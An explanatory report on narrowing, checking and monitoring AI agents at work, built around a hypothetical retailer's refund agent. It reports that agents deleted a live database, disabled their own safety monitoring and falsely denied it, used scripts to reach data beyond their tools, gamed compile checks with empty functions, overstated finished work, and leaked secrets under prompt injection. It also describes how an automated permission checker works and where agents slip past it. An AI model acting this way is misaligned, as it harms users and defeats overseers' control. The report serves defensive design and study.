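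A firm can also restrict who uses the agent. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 52% of the deployed systems mainly served employees and 40% mainly served outside customers. Teams said they started with employees because errors do less damage inside the firm and someone is on hand to notice them. The retailer could let clerks use the refund agent for a few months before customers do, though this would delay the faster service for customers. Good results with clerks may not carry over to customers, because clerks know which details matter, and Rabanser and colleagues found that many models did noticeably worse when the wording of a request changed. The trial would be more informative if clerks pasted in customers' original messages.

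### What deployed agents have in common

Pan and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how common these limits are. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use. They also surveyed 306 practitioners and analyzed the 86 responses that described systems at those stages. Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which developers define the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox where mistakes couldn't reach live systems. In the survey, 68% of systems ran about ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five.

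The sample can't show whether limits got these agents into production, because it contains only deployed systems and no failed projects for comparison. Suppose firms start 100 agent projects, 80 with structured workflows and 20 without, and one in five of each kind reaches deployment. Sixteen of the 20 deployed agents would then have structured workflows, as in the interviews, even though structure made no difference to success. The type of work could also explain the pattern, since a simple, repetitive task is easier to lay out in advance and easier for an agent to get right.

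In the survey, research prototypes ran for more steps than deployed agents. Teams may have cut back their agents to make them reliable, as several described doing, or the more ambitious prototypes may simply be at an earlier stage. Participants came largely from the researchers' professional networks and described their own systems. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results as qualitative evidence about how teams approach deployment rather than as lasting estimates of how common each practice is.

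A smaller study of software development, *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), helps explain why firms hold back. It draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. At seven companies, the most advanced use in regular production was an AI assistant. Four gave agents bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analyzing logs, and one ran workflows in which several agents passed work to each other.

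Four of the 12 companies had experimented with more ambitious agents than they used in production. One, which works under safety regulation, had built a group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. Safety work required documented limits on the system's behavior, which the company couldn't provide because the agents' output varied. The bounded tasks that reached production all had output that people or tests could check before it went further. This suggests that firms narrow an agent's work partly to tasks they know how to check. Bounded work can still be valuable. One company reported that its code-review agents had cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours. This study has no comparison group either.

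### Comparing narrow and broad access

The best available direct comparison is a benchmark rather than a field study. Bechard and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms, using four models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One version of the agent had a fixed list of tools, most of which performed one specific operation, such as creating an incident record. Another had a command line and could send any request that the platform's programming interface accepts. Agents with the fixed lists completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, depending on the model, compared with 73% to 79% for agents with the command line.

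Much of this gap arose because the lists lacked tools the tasks required. On the ServiceNow platform, nearly two-thirds of the tasks were impossible with the tools supplied. But when Bechard and colleagues counted only the types of task that the tools covered, agents with fixed lists still scored just 52% to 60%, against 73% to 79% with the command line. A tool for creating incidents, for example, might let the agent fill in only a handful of the dozens of fields the platform accepts. The number of tools mattered less than their flexibility. Agents did much better with seven general tools on one platform than with 83 specific ones on another, and a single tool that could send any request performed about as well as the command line.

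The retailer should therefore narrow the task first, then give the agent everything that task requires. If the refund tool has no field for a partial refund, the agent will have to refund too much or give up. The benchmark doesn't show that broad access is safe. It measured whether agents made the requested change using ready-made tool lists that the researchers hadn't improved, and it included no attacks. A firm has to weigh the extra completed tasks against the damage an agent could do with wider access.

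Bechard and colleagues favor restricting the agent's account rather than its commands. An agent using an account with a junior clerk's rights can do only what the clerk can, however it phrases its requests. A short list of tools offers less protection than it appears to if one of them is powerful. On 12 tasks, an agent with a fixed list of tools reached data that none of them exposed. It did so by creating a script and running it on the platform's server.

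### Instructions and enforced limits

A firm can limit an agent through instructions, which the model may misinterpret or fail to follow. It can also enforce the limit with software or account permissions that block prohibited actions regardless of the model's output. The Replit agent that deleted a database in July 2025 was limited only by instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that it wiped records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes, though the user later recovered them. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was using the same database for testing and live data. The company responded by separating the two so that a mistake during development would no longer reach live data.

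An agent can also apply an instruction too broadly. In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring of their own behavior. One had been told not to send messages and decided that this included safety alerts, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports. The other removed a monitor while copying a program and then wrongly denied having done so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and was making monitoring harder for models to disable, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The retailer should keep its payment caps and activity logs on systems that the refund agent's account can't change.

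Palumbo and colleagues measured how much it helps to enforce a policy in software as well as giving it to the agent as instructions, using simulated airline and retail customer service. Three models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, always had the written policy. In half the runs, software also compared each action with rules translated from that policy and blocked any violation before it took effect. On airline tasks, enforcement raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5%, and the share of tasks completed in all four tries from 58.0% to 67.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from the 33 of 150 task-model combinations in which the software blocked an action, because the agent could then correct its mistake and continue. Retail success rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%, and Gemini did slightly worse on airline tasks with enforcement.

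Blocking an action can also leave an agent stuck. In a similar test by Sankar and colleagues, agents with only a written policy carried out at least 33 forbidden actions, and none when software enforced the policy. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent learned only that its action hadn't gone through. When the software also identified the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, and the drop from 72.7% could be due to chance. The retailer's payment system should therefore give the agent a reason when it rejects a refund.

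Enforcement works only for rules that software can apply, and its quality depends on how well people write those rules. The refund agent's limits show where judgment is still needed.

| Instruction to the agent | Enforced version | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Refund no more than $100 | The payment system rejects larger amounts | Whether $80 is the right amount |
| Pay only the original payment method | The refund tool can't send money anywhere else | Whether the agent chose the right order |
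| Handle only unworn goods | A returns form asks about wear and sends worn items to staff | Whether the customer answered honestly |
| Promise only what the policy allows | The agent chooses from approved replies | Whether it chose the right reply |

### When narrowing fails

Sending hard cases to staff works only if the retailer can recognize them before the agent starts. A message about a torn jacket may read the same whether the courier or the customer tore it. If the retailer can identify only 150 of the 250 harder requests, the other 100 reach the agent, which gets 14 of them wrong along with 15 of the easy ones. The weekly loss is $1,624 instead of $840.

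Past records can help a firm decide which work to give the agent. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) proposes using the firm's event logs, before deployment, to find the parts of a workflow that suit an agent, which are those with enough past cases to learn from, fairly predictable next steps and affordable oversight. But a firm can't use a log to separate cases by a detail that nobody recorded. If returns staff never noted how a jacket was torn, the retailer will have to start collecting that information or keep all torn jackets away from the agent.

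Narrowing can also leave too little work to justify the cost of connecting the agent to the firm's systems. Suppose the connection costs $60,000 and each request the agent handles saves six minutes of a clerk's time, worth $3. With 750 requests a week, the agent saves $2,250 of clerks' time and loses $840 through errors, so the retailer recovers its investment in about 43 weeks, leaving aside the time spent on checks. If the retailer gives the agent only 100 requests a week, it saves $300 a week and takes almost four years to recover the investment, even if the agent never makes a mistake. Integration was an obstacle in five of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, where fitting the agent into older systems and their security rules reduced what it could do or where the firm could use it.

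A limit on individual actions may not prevent harm from a series of permitted ones. Two $90 refunds for the same jacket both pass a $100 cap, and an agent might send the second because it never received confirmation of the first. To prevent this, the payment system has to count a refund as soon as the agent requests it and allow only one per item.

Some combinations of permissions are harder to foresee. Palumbo and colleagues tested an agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, that needed to read files and send email for its job. A document from outside the company contained instructions to send secret files to an attacker. With only a written warning against leaks, the agent sent them in all five trials. When the researchers added a rule that blocked email to outsiders once the agent had read both untrusted and sensitive material, it leaked no secrets and still completed its ordinary task every time.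 On a larger set of tasks, a more elaborate rule based on where the agent's information came from cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. Rules based on an agent's earlier steps close gaps that simple limits leave, but they can block a lot of legitimate work.

Finally, handing work back to people takes time. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps in which a person checks only the final output of each unbroken run of AI steps. Giving a person a step in the middle of a run splits the run in two and adds another check. Leaving the step to AI can therefore take less time overall, even if a person would do that step better.

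Suppose a clerk needs six minutes to handle a refund by hand and two minutes to check one the agent has completed. The agent is weak at applying the policy, so the retailer gives that step to the clerk. The clerk now spends two minutes reading the message and the order, one minute deciding, and two minutes checking the finished refund. The time saved per request falls from four minutes to one, and the customer waits for the clerk twice.

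Demirer and colleagues find patterns in workplace data that fit the model. Among similar steps in different workflows, AI is more likely to do those whose neighboring steps it also does. AI also does less of the work in workflows where the steps suited to it are scattered than in workflows where they are next to each other. These correlations don't directly measure how much work a handover adds, but they suggest that the retailer should usually pass an entire difficult refund to a clerk rather than have the clerk step in halfway through every refund.

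## Making the agent's output cheaper to check

The refunds that stay with the agent still need checking. Suppose a clerk takes four minutes to check one: a minute and a half to find the order and the policy clause, a minute to compare the amounts, and a minute and a half to decide whether the customer's photograph shows a fault the policy covers. Software can do most of the finding and comparing.

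Work is easy to check when it has an objective test or a known right answer, when it consists of small changes that a reviewer can judge separately, or when each claim comes with its evidence. Only part of a refund is easy to check. The order record shows how much the customer paid, and software can confirm that the money went back to the same card, but no record shows whether a seam tore because the stitching was weak.

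It also helps to write down the rules the work has to satisfy. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). When the model had to infer the rules from the code, it found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and eight by trying to argue informally that the code was correct. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found 20 by review and 21 by informal argument. Most firms would gain less, because the researchers knew which rule each bug broke, while a firm has to write its rules before it knows which ones the agent will break.

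### Formats, changes, sources and records

The easiest method to set up is a fixed output format that software checks. The refund agent fills in a form with the order number, item, amount, reason and policy clause. Software rejects the form if a field is empty, the order number has too few digits or the amount is negative. This catches incomplete and impossible answers but can't catch a plausible wrong one, such as a refund for the jacket when the customer sent back the trousers.

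When the agent edits an existing document or record, software can show the reviewer only what changed. If the agent updates 12 prices in a list of 3,000, the clerk reads 12 lines and knows that the other 2,988 haven't changed. Software has to make the comparison because the agent's own summary might leave out a change. The clerk still won't see changes that the agent should have made but didn't, or that an advertisement still quotes an old price. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point about programmers, who may approve a short list of changes without seeing the riskiest decisions.

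Links from claims to source passages save the reviewer from searching. If the agent writes that the policy covers torn seams for 90 days, the clerk can click through to the clause and read it. Software can also confirm that a quoted passage appears in the document. But the clerk still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, and the agent has chosen which passages to show. A clerk who searched the policy itself might have noticed the next clause, which excludes sale items.

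In reconciliation, software compares the agent's figures with records that somebody else produced, such as the payment and the warehouse's scan of the returned jacket. This is more work to build because the software has to connect to other systems. A match doesn't show that the records are right or that the customer deserves a refund, and it shows nothing if the agent wrote the record itself.

Suppose the links cut the clerk's searching from 90 seconds to 15 and reconciliation removes the minute spent comparing amounts. Checking a refund then takes an average of 1.75 minutes instead of 4, and the clerk spends nearly all of that time on the photograph.

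### Test suites and the port of Bun

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It can check behavior that no reviewer could follow by reading the code, but someone has to write the tests, and the tests cover only the situations their writers thought of.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the best-documented large example. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026 he used about 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The change added more than a million lines, too many to review line by line.

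Sumner checked the result mainly against Bun's existing test suite. The tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new version only when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with none skipped or deleted, and confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

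The Rust compiler provided a second check by rejecting several kinds of memory error that had caused many of Bun's crashes. It doesn't reject them in sections that programmers mark as unsafe, which made up about 4% of the new code. Other copies of Claude also reviewed each change, and Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did. One came from an assertion that looks the same in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside it, but the Rust version skips that code in the copy that goes to users. This removed a necessary step, so some web projects stopped refreshing properly during development. Another regression came from a placeholder value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but presumably no test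 did.

Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size, and the team fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release. But the count comes from Bun's own team, which works for Anthropic, and Sumner published it when the new version was still a preview for most users. By then, Anthropic's coding tool had been running on the new version for about three weeks.

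The port was an unusually favorable case because the tests already existed and the goal was to change as little behavior as possible. The Ladybird browser project chose its first AI-assisted port for similar reasons, starting with parts of its JavaScript engine that were fairly self-contained and had extensive tests (Willison, 2026). A firm that wants an agent to write something new has no such tests, and if the agent writes them too, the same misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the code and the tests.

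### Comparing with an original program

If an older program already does the job, a firm can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The original supplies the right answer for any input, so nobody has to write out the expected results. Similarly, the retailer could give the agent last year's refund requests and compare its decisions with the clerks'.

The number of comparisons limits what agreement between two programs can show. In Bitcoin We Trust's *Bitcoin's 21 Million Limit Doesn't Enforce Itself* describes an engineer, Keagan McClelland, who is rewriting parts of Bitcoin's rules in a form that allows mathematical proof. McClelland ran the new version against the standard Bitcoin software on 100,000 generated inputs and found no disagreement. If the two disagreed on 0.003% of such inputs, a test of that size would still find no disagreement about 5% of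 the time. The result therefore makes a higher rate unlikely, but only for inputs like the generated ones and for the parts of transaction handling that McClelland compared. An attacker could choose inputs deliberately, for example by constructing a transaction that spends the same money twice, like the one involved in a Bitcoin bug that developers found in 2018.

Output that matches the original also repeats its mistakes. Bun's port copied an error in how the old code counted entries in a list, and that error then caused crashes because of the placeholder number. If last year's clerks were too generous with torn jackets, an agent that matches them perfectly will be too generous as well.

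### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Even thorough testing tries a limited number of inputs, while a machine-checked proof can cover every input that meets stated conditions. Such proofs have been rare because they took so much labor. The proofs for CompCert, a compiler that its developers proved correct, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

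Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned each test's expected outcome into a mathematical statement about the compiled program, then wrote a proof, which a proof checker called Rocq accepted or rejected.

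RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 in a typical proof. Reading a typical proof at one line per second would take 167 hours, but nobody has to, because Rocq checks every step. The work also turned up bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

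Claude's proofs are precise and fairly narrow. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that for 239 test programs built from the libraries, any input under 64 MB leads to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs don't show that the libraries give the right output, since a decoder that turned every photograph into a black square could satisfy the same property. They also don't cover parts of a library that the test programs don't reach. Claude fixed some of the code before proving anything about it, so those guarantees don't extend to people still running the old version. Claude found no proof for some programs, so 123 is a count of successes rather than a success rate.

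The proofs also rely on a model of the computer that assumes a single-threaded program running on a RISC-V processor with a simplified version of Linux. Most servers and desktop computers have x86 processors, which run different compiled code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says x86 is notably harder to model, but Leip's team published a proof that same month covering the behavior of an entire x86 Linux program.

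Errors can survive in whatever a proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes fed generated inputs to a compression program that its developers had proved correct with another proof checker, Lean. The proof didn't cover Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run, and the tests exposed a memory error there. People can also prove something different from what they meant. Anthropic's FlashProve, which produces evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply, exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code. The developers don't promise that the three match, so somebody has to read the formal statements by hand, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

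In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part will be stating what the program should do. Translation partly avoids this problem because the original defines the right result. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI models translated the 1,276 statements in a logic textbook and proved that the translations matched the originals. They completed 97% on their own. People spent about two days on six of the hardest, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people more than two and a half years of work.

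The retailer could use proof for the software that calculates refunds, whose rules are exact. It can't prove that a jacket arrived torn.

### Where agents have been adopted

If easy checking makes agents more useful, we would expect firms to use them most where they can test the output. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Assistance to Autonomy*, looked for this pattern in a systematic review of agents in software development. They searched four research databases, narrowed about 1,600 records with the help of AI models, and read the 92 studies that remained.

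| Phase of development | Studies | Studies in industrial settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 20 | 1 |
| Testing | 18 | 5 |
| Deployment and operations | 14 | 2 |
| Writing code | 12 | 0 |
| Requirements, design and project management | 13 | 2 |
| Several phases | 15 | 4 |

They conclude that adoption depends mainly on being able to verify output. About 70% of the studies concern the first four phases in the table, where software can run the result and report success or failure. Testing has more industrial studies than any other phase.

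The counts for industry are less convincing. Only eight of the 64 studies in those four phases (13%) took place in industrial settings, compared with two of 13 (15%) in requirements, design and project management. Only one of the 32 studies on writing and maintaining code was industrial, although that work also produces testable output. The researchers suggest that passing the available tests isn't enough because real codebases are large and old and have unwritten constraints. (The review puts the industrial total at 13, but its breakdown adds up to 14.) With numbers this small, one or two more studies could change the ranking.

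The review also excluded company reports and blog posts, where firms often first describe their agents, so it would have left out Sumner's account of Bun. The absence of industrial coding studies therefore reflects what had appeared in peer-reviewed journals and conferences, even though agents were writing a great deal of commercial code by late 2026.

The details of the industrial systems support the conclusion better than the counts do. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that firms dealt with unpredictable agents in similar ways, by limiting them to predefined actions, requiring structured output, and testing each stage to stop errors from passing to the next. In one system for deciding whether car software was ready for release, one agent planned freely, but the agent that carried out the plan could choose only from a fixed list of actions.

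### When feedback is slow or ambiguous

An agent that prepares applications for insurance approval, like the one Pan and colleagues described, gets much poorer feedback than a programming agent. Suppose it sends 50 applications a week and the insurer takes six weeks to answer. If the agent misunderstands a rule, it will have sent about 300 faulty applications before the first refusal arrives. Even then, the refusal may not reveal the mistake, because the insurer might have refused a correct application too. An approval doesn't show that the application was correct, since the insurer may have overlooked the error.

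The firm can still make part of this work easy to check. Software can confirm that the application includes every document the insurer requires and that its dates match the patient's record. A clinician then only has to judge whether the medical argument is sound.

In security research, one part of a task can be much easier than another. Claude Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and outside firms reviewed 1,900 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The reviewers confirmed that 91% were real, although the sample probably wasn't random. The model's severity ratings were much less reliable. Among 27 vulnerabilities with official entries, independent scorers and the software's maintainers disagreed with the model's rating in 14 cases, and in 13 of those the model had rated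 the flaw too high. Triggering a flaw can often confirm that it exists, but its severity depends on how organizations set up the software and what access an attacker would already need, which the source code may not show.

Hong's November 2026 test at Epoch AI involved work of this harder kind, and no model met the group's standard for employees. Staff graded the results by hand against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, so the index did not reflect a large difference in how well they did this work. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. One small organization's tasks may not represent other firms' work, but any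 firm can run the same kind of test on its own tasks.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A firm that asked such a model to choose between its own report and an employee's would tend to keep the model's, even if the employee's was better. The firm can't rely on spotting obvious blunders either. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* finds that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe and presumably harder to turn into a checklist.

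### Whether people catch more errors when checking is easier

Making output easier to check helps only if people check it. In early experiments, people often accepted wrong AI answers just as readily when an explanation came with them. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that many explanations hadn't reduced that effort.

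In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the answer easy to check, but they made little difference when the maze was easy. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced their reliance on wrong ones. A maze is an ideal case, though, because anyone can see whether a highlighted path runs through a wall.

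Later experiments used language models and factual questions, where an explanation can be fluent and false. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2024) had 80 online workers judge whether claims were true. Those who read a model's explanation were faster than those who read search results, and about as accurate overall, but they trusted the explanation too much when it was wrong. Having the model argue both for and against the claim reduced this overreliance, but people still did no better than with search results alone.

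*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested the effects of explanations and sources separately in an experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Together, the results favor showing people evidence they can examine themselves over giving them the agent's reasons. The retailer should put the customer's photograph beside the policy clause and leave out the agent's paragraph on why the refund is justified. None of these experiments involved employees checking an agent's work day after day, so the size of the benefit in an office is unknown.

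### Passing the check without doing the job

The main danger of an automatic check is that the agent satisfies it without achieving its purpose. During the Bun port, Sumner told Claude to get every part of the program to compile. Claude sometimes did so by replacing functions that caused errors with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. It also added long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Bun's test suite would probably have exposed many of the empty functions later, but a firm that checked only whether the code compiled would have accepted them.

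A weak check can also make an agent look far more reliable than it is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an evaluation in which one model submitted finished work in every trial but solved the problem in only 44%. More capable models don't necessarily avoid this. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi gives his impression, rather than a measurement, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

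People can cause the same failure without any trickery by the agent. Suppose the retailer adjusts the agent's instructions each week to raise the share of refunds that match the order record exactly. Full refunds always match and partial ones don't, so the agent gradually starts paying in full for jackets with a missing button. The share of refunds that pass this check rises from 90% to 97%. If the share of passing refunds that are correct falls from 98% to 93% over the same period, wrong refunds that pass rise from 1.8% to 6.8% of all refunds.

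The retailer can detect this by having a clerk fully check a random sample of the refunds that passed. It should also prevent the agent from changing the checks, and hide some tests from both the agent and the people adjusting it. If the sample shows that passing is no longer good evidence that a refund is correct, the retailer needs to replace the check instead of trying to raise the agent's score on it.

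### Who pays for the checks

Links and reconciliation save the retailer's clerk two and a quarter minutes per refund, worth about $1.13 at $30 an hour. If the clerk checks 800 refunds a week, the retailer saves $900 a week. If the system costs $18,000 to build and $300 a week to maintain as policies and software change, the net saving is $600 a week, and the retailer recovers the build cost in 30 weeks. With only 100 checks a week, the saving would be about $113, which doesn't cover maintenance.

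The two large software projects avoided much of this work because other people had already done it. Bun's developers had built the test suite for their own use. The libraries' fuzz tests came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs in open-source software. In both cases the existing tests defined what the agents had to achieve. A firm deciding where to use agents first should therefore look for work that already has good tests or reliable records. In many offices, this is work in accounts, stock control or payroll, where people have long reconciled figures.

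Proofs repay their cost fastest when many people use the same code. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as one of the lower-risk investments. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of earlier proofs to lower the cost further. But a proof applies to one version of a program, so each change to the code means redoing at least some of the work.

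An agent's operator can also leave the checking to others. By October 2026, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in other people's software but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, analyzed 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, so the sender doesn't pay for the time they spend on false reports.

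The sender can usually check the output with less effort than the recipient. An agent that reports a flaw can attach an input that triggers it, so that a maintainer can confirm the flaw by running one command. The same applies within a firm. If the retailer's marketing department runs an agent that sends the finance department 200 spending requests a week, marketing has little reason to do the extra work of adding links and matching records unless finance can send back requests that lack them.

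## Letting software check the work and pass doubtful cases to people

The retailer could have a second AI model, rather than a clerk, judge whether a photograph shows a manufacturing fault. Like the software that compares refunds with order records, this model would be an automated checker, meaning software that accepts, blocks or flags an agent's work. Clerks would then handle only the doubtful cases that the checker escalates, or passes to them.

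### How a threshold divides the work

The agent prepares a refund, and the checker scores it, for example by estimating the chance that the refund is wrong. The retailer might release refunds that score below 10%, send those between 10% and 90% to clerks, and block those above 90% and return them to the agent to try again. Clerks also check a random sample of the released refunds.

To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out blocking and suppose the agent prepares 1,000 refunds and gets 100 wrong. At a middle threshold, the checker has a false-negative rate of 20%, so it releases 20 of the wrong refunds and escalates 80. It has a false-positive rate of 5%, so it also escalates 45 of the 900 correct ones. The clerk looks at 125 cases instead of 1,000. A lower threshold escalates more of everything:

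| Threshold | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Cases sent to the clerk | Errors released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 1% | 69 | 40 |
| Middle | 20% | 5% | 125 | 20 |
| Strict | 5% | 25% | 320 | 5 |

Moving from the lenient to the middle threshold adds 56 checks and catches 20 more errors, or about three checks per error. Moving from middle to strict takes 13 checks per additional error. On the earlier figures, a missed error costs $60, an error caught before payment costs $5, and a 1.75-minute check costs about $0.88. Catching an error therefore saves $55, enough to cover about 63 checks, so the strict threshold is worth its extra checks. If catching an error saved only $10, the middle threshold would be better.

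These counts hold only if the clerk spots every escalated error. If the clerk spots 90% of them, 28 errors get through at the middle threshold rather than 20.

Escalated cases can't be used to measure the errors that the checker releases. Suppose an update makes the checker miss half of all errors instead of a fifth. The clerk now finds 50 errors instead of 80, so the agent appears to have improved. Reviewing a large enough random sample of released refunds can distinguish a better agent from a worse checker. At the middle threshold, 2.3% of released refunds are wrong, so about one in ten random samples of 100 would contain no errors. An error-free sample of 100 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes an error-free sample of about 300.

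### Anthropic's two-stage checker

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the March 2026 design of an automated checker for the company's programming agent. The checker decides whether a command goes beyond what the user authorized. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits later. The checker, a separate AI model (Claude Sonnet 4.6), reviews most other actions, including system commands and web requests, before they run.

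The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to classify a dangerous command as safe, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. But when Anthropic included the extra text, the checker did worse on cases of overreach. Removing the user's messages as well led to the fewest misses, but the checker then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

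The check has two stages because reasoning carefully about every command would cost too much. In the first stage, the model gives a one-word answer without reasoning. It is told to block when in doubt, so it blocks many harmless commands. Only blocked commands reach the second stage, where the model gets the same material but reasons before answering. The second stage can lift a block but can't add one, so it reduces false alarms but may let more harmful commands through.

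The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, and the two stages together 0.4%. Of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%, or about nine actions.

The sample of 52 is small, so even if it were random, nine misses would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wasn't random, because Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a checker to catch.

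In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the checker's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

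Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when real overreach is rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 oversteps. Out of 100,000 actions, the checker would block 83 of the 100 bad ones and about 400 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. Anthropic limits the disruption by returning a blocked action to the agent, which usually finds another way. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In unattended runs, where there may be nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest, according to Anthropic's later documentation.

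### Newer figures and an outside test

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports newer results, from August. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks came from a set that Anthropic never had access to, so the improvement didn't come only from fixing known examples. In a separate trial with 1,053 paid testers, the checker blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. These figures don't update the 17%, because they measure how well the checker catches planted attacks rather than an agent's own well-meant overreach.

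Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a much worse result in April in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the limits weren't, such as which files a cleanup should cover. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the system let through 81% of those that went too far. One reason was that the checker never received 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits inside the project folder. When the usual command for a job wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. The checker also missed 70.3% of the bad actions among the 160 it did receive, and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

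Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. A checker's error rate depends on the cases it checks. A retailer whose customers write vague messages should expect results closer to Ji and colleagues' than to Anthropic's, and should measure the error rate on its own customers' requests. It should also look for ways around the checker. If the checker examines refunds but not store credit, the agent can still give money away as store credit.

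### Why the agent's own confidence is a weak signal

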